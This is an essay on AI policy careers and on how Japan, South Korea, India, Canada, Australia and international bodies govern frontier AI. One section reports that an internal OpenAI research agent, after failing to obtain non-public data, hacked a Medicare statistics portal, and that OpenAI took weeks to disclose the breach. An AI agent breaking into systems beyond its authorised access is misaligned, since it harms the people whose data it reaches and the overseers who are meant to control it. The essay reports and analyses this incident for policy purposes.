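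Foreigners cannot become Chinese civil servants. Some work at universities and companies in China, and TC260 has allowed a few foreign technology companies to join its work on standards. Others study Chinese policy from abroad or arrange unofficial meetings between experts. This work can reach Chinese officials without any privileged contact. Almost every early article on deepfakes in Chinese state media cited American research, and in 2019 a Beijing newspaper used an explanatory video from the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank. Clear public writing on a new problem may therefore be one of a foreigner's better options, particularly before Chinese regulators have settled on a solution.

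China's counter-espionage law, broadened in 2023, covers documents and data related to national security and interests without precisely defining that category. An interview about AI policy could be risky if it touches on military or unpublished government work. Foreign non-profits also need official permission to operate in mainland China. The risks in a person's home country vary, but governments usually ask applicants for security clearances about foreign travel, relatives and contacts. Years in China do not automatically disqualify an applicant, though they can make the check much longer. Money from a Chinese government body is harder to explain than a language course. Careful records of contacts and funding from the start are useful for people who may later want national-security work.

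## Other national governments and international bodies

Japan, South Korea, India, Canada and Australia mostly govern AI models that foreign companies build, because none of them is home to a leading frontier developer. Their laws have to reach those companies through the services they sell, the data centres they want to build or the chips they need. All five have a public AI institute, but none of these institutes can stop a model's release.

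| Country | Lead office | Binding AI law | What the institute can do | Who can block a measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | AI Strategic Headquarters, under the prime minister | AI Promotion Act, without penalties for companies | Writes testing guides and evaluates models with partners | Governing-party committees before a bill reaches parliament; the upper house, unless two-thirds of the lower house override it |
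| South Korea | Presidential council for strategy; Ministry of Science and ICT for the law | AI Basic Act, with small fines after a grace period | Assesses safety, with a basis in statute | The National Assembly and its committees; the president's veto |
| India | Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology | No general AI law | Coordinates research at universities and other bodies | The cabinet; the governing party's coalition partners |
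| Canada | Federal industry department, with a minister for AI | A proposed act lapsed in January 2025 | Funds research and tests models with partners | The House of Commons; a prime minister who ends the session early |
| Australia | Office of AI in the prime minister's department | None yet; a bill is due in 2027 | Tests models and advises regulators | The cabinet; the Senate, where the government needs other parties' votes |

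### Coordination in Japan and legal duties in South Korea

Japan's parliament passed the AI Promotion Act in May 2025. The Act created a headquarters whose main task is to draft a national AI plan. The prime minister leads it, and every cabinet minister is a member. The cabinet approved the first plan that December. Officials can investigate cases in which AI harms people's rights and then advise the company involved. Companies are supposed to cooperate, but the Act contains no penalty for refusing.

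A ministry will find it harder to ignore a plan that its own minister helped adopt. It is less clear whether developers respond to advice. In January 2026 the Cabinet Office asked X to stop its chatbot, Grok, from producing sexualised images of real people. X restricted the feature that month, but regulators in several other countries were also pressing it to act, so its decision is weak evidence that advice works without penalties.

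South Korea has imposed legal duties through its AI Basic Act, which took effect on January 22, 2026. OECD's *Basic Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that the National Assembly combined 19 bills into the Act in December 2024. The Act regulates AI in sensitive fields such as health care and lending, labels on AI-generated content, and the safety of "high-performance" models. According to Cooley (2026), the high-performance category covers models trained with at least 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, the same figure as in California. Their developers may have to manage risks throughout a model's life and report how they do so.

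Computing power is only one of the criteria, however, and the government believed in January that no model in the world met all of them, according to The Korea Herald's *Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*. The safety duty therefore applied to no one at first. Korean officials called the duty a world first, although the EU's duties on general-purpose models had applied since the previous August.

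The penalties are also light. The ministry first orders a company to correct a violation and can fine it only if it ignores the order. The maximum fine is 30 million won (about $20,300), which a large developer would hardly notice. For at least the first year, officials are not investigating violations or imposing penalties. In the meantime, the requirement most likely to affect foreign developers is naming a local representative, which gives Korean officials someone to contact after an incident. It applies to companies with at least 1 trillion won in global revenue, 10 billion won in Korean revenue or a million daily users in the country. OpenAI and Google qualify, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Korea becomes 1st nation to enact comprehensive law on safe AI usage* (2026).

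Most of the early work has had little to do with catastrophic risk. *AI기본법 곳곳 '해석 공백'…워터마크·고영향AI 혼선 여전* (조, 2026) reports that the ministry's help desk had received 461 online questions by September, 212 of them about transparency duties such as labelling. Only about ten companies had asked whether their systems counted as "high-impact", the Act's term for AI in sensitive fields. Officials hope to finish clearer guidelines on this by January 2027, according to *생명·안전 침해 땐 ‘AI 책임’ 부과* (서울신문, 2026). The science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, told the newspaper that South Korea was in no position to slow its AI development. The country's main business federation has asked for 19 changes to the law, and objects that AI used only inside a company faces the same rules as AI sold to customers (박, 2026, *사내용 AI까지 규제?*).

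In 2026, a frontier developer was compelled to do little more in South Korea than in Japan. The difference will matter more later, because Korean officials can start enforcing the Act without new legislation, and legislators who want stricter rules can amend it. Members introduced nine amendment bills between June 22 and August 3 (안, 2026, *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건*). One would let the state designate and manage models that threaten national security or public safety. Another would make companies set limits in advance on what their AI agents may do. Seven of the nine had reached committee, where most bills wait a long time.

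South Korean legislators had proposed 477 bills mentioning AI by October 19, about 4.7 times as many per month as in the previous National Assembly. To coordinate AI legislation, the presidential council told ministries on November 6 to amend the AI Basic Act or other existing laws before proposing new ones, according to OhmyNews' *쏟아지는 AI 입법에... 정부, 일관된 '입법 틀' 마련*. The council does want a separate law for defence and national security, which the Act does not cover. Of the 274 bills it sorted by purpose, 15 were on safety and trust and 102 were on misuse such as deepfakes. The council also created a task force on superintelligence, which has until June 2027 to propose ten additions to the national AI plan.

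### India, Canada and Australia before the Medicare breach

India relies on guidelines and existing laws. In November 2025, the government published AI governance guidelines under the IndiaAI Mission, its main AI programme (Hill, 2025). They promote responsible use but do not create an AI statute. When the responsible ministry wanted labels on AI-generated content, it changed its rules under an older information-technology law. This is faster than passing a new law, but the ministry can only regulate matters that the older law already covers.

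The Canadian government introduced an Artificial Intelligence and Data Act in June 2022 as part of a larger bill on privacy. A committee was still examining it in January 2025, when Prime Minister Justin Trudeau announced his resignation and had the parliamentary session ended, causing all unfinished government bills to lapse. Canada had opened an AI safety institute in November 2024 with C$50 million over five years, which survived because it did not depend on the bill.

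Australia's government also moved slowly. In November 2024, a Senate committee recommended a dedicated law on high-risk AI that would explicitly cover general-purpose models (Parliament of Australia, *Final report*, 2024). The government tabled its response about 17 months later, on April 1, 2026 (Australian Government, 2026). By then it had published a national AI plan that relied mostly on existing laws.

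Australia's policy changed in July 2026, when *AI in Australia's interests*, by Albanese, Ayres and Charlton, announced mandatory national standards and a new Office of AI in the prime minister's department. But the details concerned electricity, water, the location of data centres and protection for artists, with only a brief mention of safety.

### What the Australian inquiry got from OpenAI

On August 20, 2026, both houses of the Australian Parliament set up a joint committee on AI. The opposition had proposed it and the government agreed, according to *From patchwork to playbook* (Webb, Newcomb and colleagues, 2026). At the time, nobody in the government knew that an OpenAI agent had broken into a government website two months earlier.

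Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the breach from almost 100 pages of official emails and text messages. On June 19, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending failed to get non-public data from a health research agency, then hacked a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. OpenAI had recorded the incident internally by August 12. It emailed the agency that runs Medicare on September 10, at an address meant for tips from the public. Staff noticed the email about 36 hours later, and the prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard of the breach nine days after OpenAI sent it. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records.

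AsiaOne's *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs called to appear at Australian AI probe* (2026) reported that the Australian committee had called the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI's Sam Altman declined and sent Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, who flew to Sydney for a hearing on October 6. An Australian summons is hard to enforce against someone who stays in California, so the committee depended on OpenAI's wish to repair its reputation and do business in Australia.

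That was enough to get several useful answers. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that Kwon admitted OpenAI should have told those affected much sooner and agreed that the Medicare breach might never have become known without its email. He said OpenAI would welcome a duty to report such incidents. He also disclosed that OpenAI had increased the share of its computing power used to improve alignment (how reliably its models do what people intend) to a "low double-digit percentage".

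Kwon also said that OpenAI now monitors models in real time during training and raises an alarm if one uses the internet without authorisation, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. He said this had enabled OpenAI to tell the New South Wales government about another hack within 48 hours, a week before the hearing. OpenAI had therefore begun changing its practices before he testified, probably because of the public anger in Australia and the earlier attack on Hugging Face. The hearing put these commitments on the record, which makes it easier to hold OpenAI to them, but no outsider has checked them.

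The committee could not punish anyone, and the police did not investigate, because nobody had formally reported a crime. The detailed timeline came from government files, which a minister released on November 23 after a request from Senator Fatima Payman. A legislature can often learn more about a foreign company by demanding documents from its own ministers than by questioning the company's executives.

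On October 12 the committee wrote to Prime Minister Anthony Albanese with early advice. It wanted independent experts inside leading AI companies, and wanted companies that train new models in Australia to be required to give security agencies early access to them, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026). Four weeks later the government announced that it would create an AI safety regulator. Frontier companies would have to allow independent evaluations, publish safety frameworks and report incidents rapidly, or face "significant penalties". Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* adds that the government accepted 18 recommendations from an internal review, including one to consider a new crime for companies that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent their models from causing harm.

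The committee may not have prompted the November policy, even though the policy followed its October letter much sooner than the 17 months the 2024 inquiry had waited for a reply. The government had already promised mandatory standards in July, and the breach would have created pressure for safety rules in any case. Senator David Pocock, an independent on the committee, also said that the prime minister's office had marked up the letter before it was sent. The Queenslander's *‘Political’ concerns after AI inquiry’s letter vetted* (2026) reports that a senior adviser suggested several changes and wrote "fine" beside some passages. The committee's leaders from both main parties insisted that it was independent. If Pocock is right, the letter's resemblance to the November policy could partly reflect the government's influence on the committee.

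The final report in late November has 46 non-binding recommendations. Piper Alderman's *Australia’s AI Inquiry* (2026) explains that evaluators would get "employee-like access" to a developer's systems. Regulators could not use information from a company's compulsory incident reports to penalise it, but they could still investigate independently. This protection is sensible if the main problem is that companies stay silent, as OpenAI did for a month, but it would be too generous if companies began to treat prompt reporting as a substitute for precautions.

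### Influence without a frontier developer

Governments in this position often claim that they still have influence through chip supply chains, market access, testing, alliances and diplomacy. They have had mixed success, and some of these sources of influence are much stronger than others.

Control of the chip supply chain is these governments' strongest source of influence. In July 2023, after talks with the United States and the Netherlands, Japan began to require licences for exports of 23 types of advanced chipmaking equipment. Chinese companies could not easily replace the machines, so Japan's participation closed a gap that American rules alone could not. However, Japan had less freedom to choose the restrictions, because the pressure for them came from Washington, and the MATCH Act would increase that pressure. South Korea has a comparable position in the memory that AI chips need,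 but there is no well-known case in which it has used this position to obtain safety commitments.

India tried and failed to use access to its market to control the release of AI models. On March 1, 2024, its technology ministry told platforms to get permission before offering untested or unreliable models to Indian users. Start-ups and investors protested, and the ministry dropped the requirement two weeks later. India has one of the world's largest groups of AI users, so its market was big enough, but the ministry had no procedure for granting permission and had not prepared the companies or its own allies for the demand. South Korea gave businesses a year to prepare for its AI law. In its export guidance, *South Korea AI Basic Act*, the US International Trade Administration tells American companies to deal with the law before they launch. Light duties can evidently get companies' attention,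 though this doesn't show that they make models safer.

A government can learn from testing AI models only while it has access to them. Andrew Charlton, Australia's assistant minister for technology, announced in 2026 that the country's new institute was testing frontier models with technical partners in its first month (Charlton, in *AI Safety Forum*). But later that year, the temporary American ban on foreign testing shut out even Britain's much larger institute. The Australian committee's proposal to make early access to models a condition of training them in Australia is an attempt to solve this problem. It will work only if companies want Australian land and electricity enough to accept the condition, and if the American government allows them to.

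Governments seem more willing to share testing methods with allies than to guarantee them access to the technology. In May 2026, Australia signed agreements with its British and Canadian counterparts that give its staff access to their testing methods and expertise, which can save a new institute years of work. A month later, the US Commerce Department's order on two Anthropic models made no exception for allies.

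Japan had a modest diplomatic success in 2023, when it chaired the G7 group of large democracies. It started the Hiroshima AI Process, and that October the members agreed on a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. Developers who follow the code test models before release, publish what the models can and cannot do, and protect model weights from theft. Japan got American and European governments to agree on a text while their own AI laws were still unsettled. But no member can punish a company for ignoring the code, and companies had made similar promises to the White House a few months earlier.

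### What the international bodies can decide

The main international bodies on AI cannot impose rules on developers. They decide what to measure, which terms to use and what to ask of governments or companies, but another authority has to make the results binding.

The international network of AI institutes began work in November 2024. Its founding members include Japan, South Korea, Canada and Australia as well as the United States, Britain and the EU. Members have tested models together in several languages, mainly to find out how differences in method affect the results. They can agree on good practice for evaluations, but each institute has only the powers its own government gives it. However, the Australian report suggests that developers who train their models offshore might satisfy Australian requirements through the network, which could give a shared testing method legal weight in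 at least one country.

A United Nations General Assembly resolution created two bodies in August 2025. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve in a personal capacity and write an annual report on the evidence. Their mandate excludes military AI, and they may not tell governments which policies to adopt. The United States opposed the list of members in February 2026, but no country has a veto in the Assembly, which approved the list by 117 votes to 2. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a meeting where governments, companies and others compare approaches. The resolution scheduled it for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. The dialogue cannot adopt binding rules. The two countries with the most advanced models have their own channel for discussing AI incidents.

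The UN's advantage is that every country takes part, including India and the many states outside the smaller groups. This also makes agreement harder, and a panel drawn from so many regions and disciplines may report slowly on a technology that changes every few months. A clear finding could still help a minister in a country without its own specialists.

The G7 can act faster than larger bodies because only seven countries and the EU have to agree, but its leaders normally adopt texts by consensus, so any of them can block one. The country that chairs the group drafts the agenda, so priorities can change from year to year. Japan used its year as chair to write a code of conduct for AI developers, while Canada's 2025 summit concentrated on getting businesses to adopt AI. The United States will chair in 2027. South Korea, India and Australia are not members, though chairs often invite them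 as guests.

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, has lasting influence on AI policy despite its lack of power. Its member governments adopted principles on AI in 2019 and updated them in 2024. The principles are not binding, but the EU based the AI Act's definition of an AI system closely on the OECD's, so wording agreed in an OECD committee helps determine which companies the Act covers. The OECD also runs the reporting system for the Hiroshima code, under which about 20 organisations described their risk management in the first round in 2025. The OECD can publish and compare their answers but cannot inspect their models.

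### Delegates and secretariat staff

A negotiation at one of these bodies usually starts with a draft from the chair or the secretariat, the permanent staff who serve the members. National delegates send the draft to their governments for instructions, then propose changes. They put disputed words in brackets and trade concessions until nobody objects. Whoever writes the draft has an advantage, because delegates have limited time and tend to contest only a few phrases.

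Officials from smaller states can lead the drafting of international texts on AI. The ambassadors of Costa Rica and Spain led the negotiations on the UN resolution, writing successive drafts and deciding how to reconcile objections. At the OECD, Min Wonki, a South Korean official, chaired the group of experts whose work became the 2019 principles. Countries often trust a chair from a state that is not competing for leadership in AI. The chair still needs their consent, so neither case proves that the text would have been very different under someone else.

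Secretariat staff exercise discretion less visibly, by suggesting which experts to invite, designing questionnaires, summarising evidence and writing the background papers that delegates read before a meeting. They also follow a subject for years, while many diplomats change posts every three or four. But they cannot openly take sides between members, and much of their work depends on voluntary government funding for particular projects. A secretariat official who wants a stronger safety text generally needs a national delegate to ask for it.

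Diplomats must be citizens of the country they represent. They usually join through a competitive examination and have little control over whether they are ever assigned to AI. Specialists in a technology ministry may reach international AI negotiations sooner, because foreign ministries often lack people who understand the subject. The OECD hires mainly from its member countries, which excludes most Indian citizens. The UN recruits from every member state and runs a junior entry examination for people aged 32 or under from countries with too few UN staff. Some governments pay for their citizens to spend two or three years in a UN office as junior professional officers.

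### Working at home or moving abroad

For a citizen of a smaller state, working in their own country makes most sense when its government is about to make a specific decision and has few people who understand it. Australia now meets both conditions. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the November announcement set no starting date and no threshold for which companies the rules will cover. Someone in Canberra will have to propose that threshold before the bill reaches Parliament in 2027. South Korean officials are rewriting their guidelines on a similar schedule. In Washington or Brussels, the same person would probably join a larger team with more experienced colleagues.

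Moving abroad makes more sense when the home government has no decision pending, or when the person first needs skills that the government cannot teach. Experience gained abroad can later strengthen a small office at home. Australia's institute, for example, has hired people who had worked at Britain's institute and at Google DeepMind. The options depend heavily on nationality. Australians, Canadians and Indians can apply for many British civil service jobs because they are Commonwealth citizens, but Japanese and South Korean citizens generally cannot. Most US federal posts require American citizenship, so for many people, moving to the United States means joining a company, a university or a think tank.

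The Medicare breach shows what each choice can offer. An OpenAI employee who insisted on telling Australia in August could have saved four weeks, which no Australian official could have done. Once the email arrived, an official in Canberra who recognised its importance could have saved most of the nine days before the prime minister's office heard about it.

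## Careers that lead to these posts, and the evidence for the advice

Beginners can apply directly for very few of the US posts that influence AI risk policy. People usually reach these posts by working their way up in Congress, taking a fellowship, joining a think tank aligned with a party that later wins the presidency, bringing technical skills to an agency, or standing for election. Much of the advice on choosing between these routes comes from 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that helps people find careers with a large social effect.

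| Route | Usual steps | Time | Eligibility | Why people drop out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Congress | Intern, junior aide, legislative assistant, committee aide | Two to three years at best to an influential policy role | Few formal credentials; some offices hire green card holders | Low pay, long hours, or an employer who loses an election |
| Fellowship | Application, training, placement, permanent job | Six months to two years in the placement | Depends on the programme | Few places, and no guaranteed job afterwards |
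| Think tank to appointment | Junior researcher, known expert, political appointee | Several years, then a wait for the right president | Citizens, nearly always with ties to the president's party | The party loses, or the candidate fails political vetting |
| Technical job in an agency | Degree or industry work, application, often a security clearance | Months to more than a year for hiring and clearance | Citizens, with rare exceptions | Slow hiring, and better pay in industry |
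| Elected office | Earlier career, primary, general election | One campaign or several | Citizens aged at least 25 for the House and 30 for the Senate | Most candidates lose |

### From intern to committee aide

A congressional career often starts with an internship or a job answering phones, then a job drafting replies to constituents. The next step is legislative assistant, a role covering several policy subjects, which might include AI, farming and transport. 80,000 Hours thinks a strong performer can go from intern to an influential policy role in two to three years. Few people can count on that, since the average personal aide in the House leaves Congress after just over two years.

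Committee jobs are scarcer, and committee staff write more of the legislation. An aide has the best chance of getting one if their employer sits on the committee or its staff director already knows their work. The majority party hires more people because it normally gets about two-thirds of a House committee's staff budget. When Democrats take over both chambers in January 2027, their committee chairs will need to recruit, and many Republican committee aides will lose their jobs.

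### Fellowships

A fellowship pays someone to work temporarily in a government office or think tank, so the host gains an expert at little or no cost. The American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) has run one since 1973 for people with a science doctorate or an engineering master's degree. TechCongress places mid-career technologists in Congress.

The Horizon Fellowship, which specialises in AI, biotechnology and other emerging technologies, does not require policy experience. *Want to work on US emerging tech policy*, a call for applications, describes placements of one to two years after ten weeks of part-time remote training. Citizens and green card holders can apply, but the executive branch has few openings for green card holders. *2026 Horizon Fellowship*, an online listing, gives placements of 6 to 12 months for the latest group. Applications closed in late August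 2025 for jobs that started the following summer. The listed pay is $113,000 a year, or $75,000 for junior fellows, which is well above what most junior congressional aides earn.

### Appointments, technical jobs and elections

Think tanks employ many of the people who later become political appointees. A junior researcher publishes reports, meets congressional staff and becomes known for a subject. After an election, the incoming president's team fills thousands of jobs in a few months, and a senior colleague who gets one may bring junior researchers along. Only about 225 of these jobs are in the Executive Office of the President, which contains the main White House policy offices.

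Elite degrees help more under some presidents than others. 80,000 Hours reports that 41 per cent of mid-level and senior White House staff had Ivy League degrees under Biden, compared with 21 per cent in Trump's first term. Dean Ball was already known for writing about AI when he joined the White House, but he was also a good match for the administration he joined, and most outside experts never get such an offer.

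Technical specialists can apply directly to the AI testing centre, the Energy Department's laboratories or the intelligence agencies. Agencies can also borrow staff from universities and some non-profits under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, usually for up to two years at first. Specialists can also work as contractors advising DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Some later become DARPA programme managers, who often control more than $10 million a year. Secret work requires a security clearance, which recent drug use or close ties to foreigners can delay or prevent. It helps to keep a record of addresses and foreign travel for the previous ten years.

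One well-known route closed in February 2025, when President Trump ended the Presidential Management Fellows programme, which brought people with advanced degrees into agencies. *AI policy in the US government*, an 80,000 Hours career review from before the 2026 midterms, still listed the programme as a way into the White House, though the review warns that specific recommendations about agencies and roles "age quickly".

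80,000 Hours' *Working in US AI policy* (2019) estimates surprisingly high odds of getting into Congress for those who try: between 1 in 8 and 1 in 12 for graduates of Harvard and Yale law schools, and about 1 in 40 for congressional staffers. People who expect to lose tend not to run, so the odds would probably be worse for a graduate or staffer picked at random.

### What fellowship retention rates show

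Horizon's job advertisement *Senior Program Associate* says that more than 80 fellows have started full-time placements since 2022, that another 35 are due to start in 2026, and that every fellow has found a placement. Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026), repeating Horizon's own description, says that over 90 per cent of alumni went on to full-time roles in policy and government.

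These figures do not measure how many careers the fellowship changed, because Horizon chooses capable people who already want to work in policy, and many of them would have found a way in without it. Suppose 90 of 100 fellows stay in policy, and 60 of 100 equally good applicants whom Horizon turned down also find policy jobs. The fellowship would then have changed about 30 careers. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, an evaluation for donors, found that every fellow who had finished had stayed in policy or public service, but considered it too early to judge the effect on their careers. The fellows it interviewed said Horizon had influenced their decision to enter public service. That is useful evidence, though people who have just received a good job may overestimate how much they needed the help.

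A comparison with unsuccessful applicants is more informative. The People Lab's *How do public service fellowship programs impact fellows’ career trajectories?* covers more than 2,000 applicants to four US programmes. Fellows were 30 percentage points more likely than unsuccessful finalists to hold a government job in the year after the fellowship, and were still more likely to work in government up to eight years after starting it. Finalists had similar motivation, so comparing the two groups removes much of the selection bias, but some remains if the programmes picked the finalists with the best prospects.

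A fellowship could have a large effect on careers but a smaller one on policy. If a fellow gets a permanent post that an equally good candidate would otherwise have filled, the fellowship has changed who works in government without improving the work. The effect on policy is probably larger in offices that had nobody who understood AI and no money to hire anyone.

### The dispute over who pays the fellows

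In October 2023 the news site Politico published *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*. It reported that Open Philanthropy, a foundation financed mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, was funding Horizon fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Some of the fellows were working on AI policy while Congress was considering how to regulate the industry.

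Critics saw a conflict of interest, because Open Philanthropy had given money to OpenAI and had personal and financial links to Anthropic. They also feared that the fellows would steer Congress towards speculative catastrophes and away from present harms such as discrimination. Some thought a licensing system for advanced AI would protect the leading companies from competitors.

Horizon replied that it did not promote particular policies, and Open Philanthropy denied directing the fellows' work. The offices that host fellows also decide whom to take and what to ask of them. These points reasonably answer the charge that a donor controls the fellows, but a donor can have influence without giving orders if a programme mostly attracts people who already share the donor's concerns. Still, knowing where fellows work and who pays them does not establish that any bill changed as a result.

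That December, Politico reported that Google, Microsoft and other technology companies were also helping to pay for AI fellows in Congress, through AAAS. Companies have a more direct financial interest in the rules than a foundation does, so the critics' argument applies at least as strongly to them. An office can reduce the problem by disclosing who funds its fellows and keeping them away from decisions that affect their funders' investments.

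The same foundation also funded some of the advice to apply. 80,000 Hours disclosed in its older article that Open Philanthropy was its largest funder. The recommendation of Horizon may still be right, but the two organisations' agreement about the fellowship's value is weaker evidence than agreement between unconnected observers would be.

### What 80,000 Hours recommends and why

In its November 2025 guide, 80,000 Hours advises people to start by building career capital, meaning the skills, contacts, credentials and reputation that help them get later posts, even if their first job has nothing to do with AI. Its rules of thumb for Congress favour the Senate over the House, committees over personal offices and the majority over the minority. Its February 2026 summary, *Many AI policy careers won't matter*, adds that people should stay flexible and avoid long qualifications such as doctorates,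 especially if they expect important decisions within a few years.

The later career review favors political appointments over civil service jobs because appointees set strategy, while civil servants mostly carry it out. It generally advises against starting in a low-level civil service job, since promotion to a senior post usually takes a long time. It makes an exception for people who already have a strong record outside government or a fairly senior civil service job.

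80,000 Hours labels the review a "medium-depth investigation", and the 2025 guide calls its rankings "best guesses". 80,000 Hours said the 2019 article drew on conversations with three senior officials, three federal employees working on science and technology, three congressional staffers, and other advisers and researchers. Most of the mid-level and senior employees could describe a large benefit from their work, such as saving the public hundreds of millions of dollars, but 80,000 Hours said it had been unable to check these stories.

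Interviews are useful for learning how an office works and what its managers look for in applicants. They are much less reliable for judging how much a job matters, because people tend to remember their successes and rarely know what a replacement would have done. Successful officials also know little about the people who followed the same path and did not succeed. 80,000 Hours accepts much of this uncertainty. It wrote in 2019 that the typical person working on AI policy would probably have little social impact, and it recommended the work because a few people might have a large one.

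The advice to aim for committees agrees with the research on congressional staff, which found that good aides add most where their employer already has power. Cases like the H200 sales, where career staff could not reverse the president's choice, give some support to the preference for appointees.

But the employees interviewed in 2019 said they did good more often by stopping unintentionally harmful policies than by starting beneficial ones. Civil servants are well placed to do this because they see drafts early and know what has failed before. Technical staff at the testing centre can also be influential from their first month if nobody else there can do the measurement. The case against junior civil service jobs therefore seems stronger for generalists than for specialists. That case also involves comparing a job that almost anyone qualified can apply for with one that the applicant may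 never be offered.

### Earlier experience and lawmaking

People who plan to run for office often take another public job first because they assume it will make them better legislators. Political scientists have tested this assumption with effectiveness scores like those in the research on congressional aides. An average legislator scores 1.

Bucchianeri, Volden and Wiseman (2020), in *Do Effective State Legislators Become Effective Lawmakers in Congress?*, scored the effectiveness of legislators in 46 states between 1989 and 2018 and followed those who reached the US House. They adjusted each state score for party control, seniority and committee chairmanships, so that a powerful position alone would not make a legislator look skilled. They also separated part-time legislatures from "professional" ones, which resemble Congress in their long sessions, good pay and large staffs.

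Members of Congress from fairly professional state legislatures scored about 10 per cent higher than members who had never served in a state legislature, and about 20 per cent higher than those from part-time legislatures. Among members from the professional legislatures, those who had outperformed expectations in their state scored 0.116 points higher in Congress than those who had underperformed, about as much as a member gains from three more terms in the House. Chairing a committee added about 2.3 points, 20 times as much.

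The evidence for that 0.116-point difference is weak. The estimate that combines state experience, professionalism and past effectiveness is 0.491, with a standard error of 0.455, so the true value could easily be zero. The pattern also disappeared when Bucchianeri and colleagues judged people by their last term in the state legislature instead of their whole record. They cite Hakeem Jeffries, who exceeded expectations in both New York and Washington, but one example doesn't make the average estimate more certain.

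Hansen and Treul (2024), in *Prior Experience and State Legislative Effectiveness*, studied state legislators' earlier careers using almost 52,000 observations, each covering one legislator in one term. Lawyers had a predicted effectiveness score of 1.28, former government employees 0.86, and former political aides, lobbyists and organisers about 1. New state senators who had served in the state's lower house scored 0.13 points higher than other new senators, but former mayors, councillors and school board members did no better than people who had never held office.

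The data do not show that government work would make a civil servant a worse legislator. They record only the job a person held on entering the legislature, so someone who spent 20 years in an agency and then opened a shop counts as a shopkeeper. People also choose their careers, and those who become lawyers may already be good at negotiating and drafting. For these reasons, Hansen and Treul make no causal claim. They also expect a long-serving chief of staff to a state speaker to have an advantage as a legislator in the same chamber, although political aides as a group performed no better than average.

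Both studies suggest that experience helps most when the old job closely resembles the new one. A state legislator who wants to pass AI laws in Congress has probably had useful practice, but a city councillor may have gained more name recognition than lawmaking skill.

### Alex Bores's campaign for Congress

Alex Bores, who sponsored New York's RAISE Act, tried to make that move in 2026 by running for the House in New York's 12th district. His platform included independent safety tests for frontier models and a possible kill switch. Micah Lasher beat him in the Democratic primary on June 23 by 39 per cent to 35, with 85 per cent of the vote counted, according to the Washington Examiner's *Micah Lasher wins Democratic primary to succeed Jerry Nadler* (2026).

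AI-related political action committees spent over $27 million on the race, according to Transformer's *What Alex Bores’ defeat tells us about AI politics*. Leading the Future, an industry group whose funders include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, spent more than $8 million against Bores. Groups that favour AI safety spent well over twice as much to support him.

Bores had more AI money behind him than against him, and some observers think the attacks made him better known, so Bores's defeat is poor evidence that the industry can remove its critics just by spending money. It also doesn't prove that voters rejected AI safety. Lasher, who won, had at least $10 million in backing from the former New York mayor Michael Bloomberg, and he promised in his victory speech not to take his cues from either of the big AI companies that had shown an interest in the race.

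Lasher's earlier career probably mattered more. He had worked for Bloomberg, Governor Kathy Hochul and Jerry Nadler, the retiring member whose seat he sought, and all three supported him. The Nation's *The New York City Race Where the Establishment Won* describes the result as a victory for the district's long-established political clubs. Both candidates had legislative experience as members of the New York State Assembly, but Lasher had built far more useful relationships as an aide.

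A state legislator who runs for Congress usually has to give up the state seat, so losing can also leave them without any office. Bores had already used his state seat to pass one of the country's few frontier AI laws. His record suggests that people who want to reduce AI risk should value a state legislature for the laws they can pass there, not only as preparation for Washington.

### Party ties, short timelines and the risk of harm

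Working in one party's congressional office can rule out later jobs with the other party. Even a small donation or membership in a partisan student group can count against an applicant for a closely vetted post. Since the 2026 midterms, Democrats can join the staff of powerful committees but have little chance of a political appointment before January 2029. Republicans can still join the administration, but their committee jobs will have less influence.

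Faking an allegiance is unwise, since the work requires years of loyalty and colleagues are likely to notice. Someone comfortable in either party could consider which has fewer people working on AI risk. Any frontier AI bill will need Republican votes in the Senate, so informed Republican aides will matter even while Democrats run the committees. Civil servants can avoid choosing a party, though Schedule Policy/Career may make some of their jobs less independent.

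How long it is worth preparing depends partly on how fast a person expects AI to advance (their "timelines"). Someone who starts a six-year doctorate in 2027 will finish in 2033. 80,000 Hours suggests short or part-time master's degrees, fellowships and congressional jobs instead if the most important decisions will come in the next three to five years. Skipping a doctorate would make most people ineligible for the AAAS fellowship.

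80,000 Hours thinks some career capital is usually still worth acquiring unless a person is highly confident that AI able to match human abilities across most work will arrive by 2027. It also says that people more often overestimate than underestimate how long they need to become useful. A sensible compromise is to choose jobs that teach general policymaking and already involve AI. These jobs provide some relevant knowledge in case policy decisions come early, as well as contacts and skills that will still be valuable if they come late.

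More influence also means more opportunity to cause harm. 80,000 Hours compares AI policy with the US response to the opioid epidemic. Congress passed major laws in 2016 and 2018 that dealt mainly with prescription drugs, but deaths kept rising until 2022 because illegally made fentanyl had become the larger problem. An AI law could likewise address an outdated danger and mislead the public into thinking the government had dealt with the risk. An aide might also tie AI safety so closely to one party that the other opposes it, or help block technology that would have saved lives.

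Such mistakes are more serious given how long Freitas-Groff found that policies last. An aide can reduce the danger by asking a measure's opponents to criticise it before it becomes law, and by writing in a date when Congress must review it. Neither precaution helps much if the aide keeps quiet about doubts for fear of losing influence.

### Estimating the value of a post

The advice is easier to assess if one separates how powerful a post is from how likely a particular person is to get it. A simple estimate multiplies four numbers:

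Value of aiming for a post = chance of reaching it × chance that a key decision arises × change made relative to a replacement × size of the decision

The chance of a decision is the probability that it arises during the time the person would hold the post. The change relative to a replacement is how much the expected result would differ if this person held the post instead of whoever would otherwise have it. Size is the decision's importance on a scale where a chosen reference decision, such as whether Congress requires safety tests for frontier models, equals 1.

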